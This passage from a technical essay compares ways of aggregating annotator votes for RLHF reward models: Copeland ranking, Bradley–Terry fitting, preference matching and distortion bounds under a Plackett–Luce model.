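Fitting majority labels also makes it harder to interpret the reward as an estimate of one true quality. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2012) proves that the Copeland rule is not a maximum-likelihood method for any model in which the votes are independent readings of a correct winner or ranking. In the proof, the rule gives the same ranking for two groups of voters, with a first and b second, but ranks b first when the groups are combined. A maximum-likelihood method could not do this, because a ranking that best explains each group's independent votes also best explains all the votes together. The Bradley–Terry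 fit still maximizes the likelihood of the majority labels, but those labels only summarize the votes.

Xiao and colleagues themselves give a reason to keep the vote shares. If 60% of people prefer a and 40% prefer b, they consider it fairer for a language model to produce a 60% of the time than to always produce it. They call this preference matching, and require it whenever some Bradley–Terry model fits the votes exactly. The pooled fit meets this requirement if the language model's probabilities are proportional to exp(r). Copeland RLHF does not, because it makes the language model always produce a.

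For votes that no single Bradley–Terry model fits, they propose dividing the annotators into groups that such models do fit, and averaging the groups' response probabilities. The result can depend on how the annotators are divided, although they state that it does not. For example, if one annotator ranks a ≻ b ≻ c and another ranks c ≻ b ≻ a, treating them as one group produces a tie on every pair, so each response gets a probability of one third. Treating them as two groups gives a and c half each and b nothing. In practice, they suggest using the share of annotators who rank each response first, which would give a 60% and b 40% in the five-annotator example. In general, these first-place shares can't be calculated from majority labels or pairwise vote shares.

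The loss of average value may be smaller than all this suggests. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) studies annotators who rank responses according to a Plackett–Luce model, where β now measures how reliably differences in value determine their choices. It proves that the Copeland rule's distortion is at most

β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

however many responses there are. At β ≈ 4.60, the value used earlier to compare Borda count with Nash learning, the bound is about 4.69. That is within the range given for a Borda winner's worst case, so discarding the size of majorities need not make the worst case any worse. If the Copeland winner is also a Condorcet winner, the bound falls to the same value as for Nash learning. These guarantees assume enough annotators for each recorded majority to match the population's, which one label per pair cannot provide.
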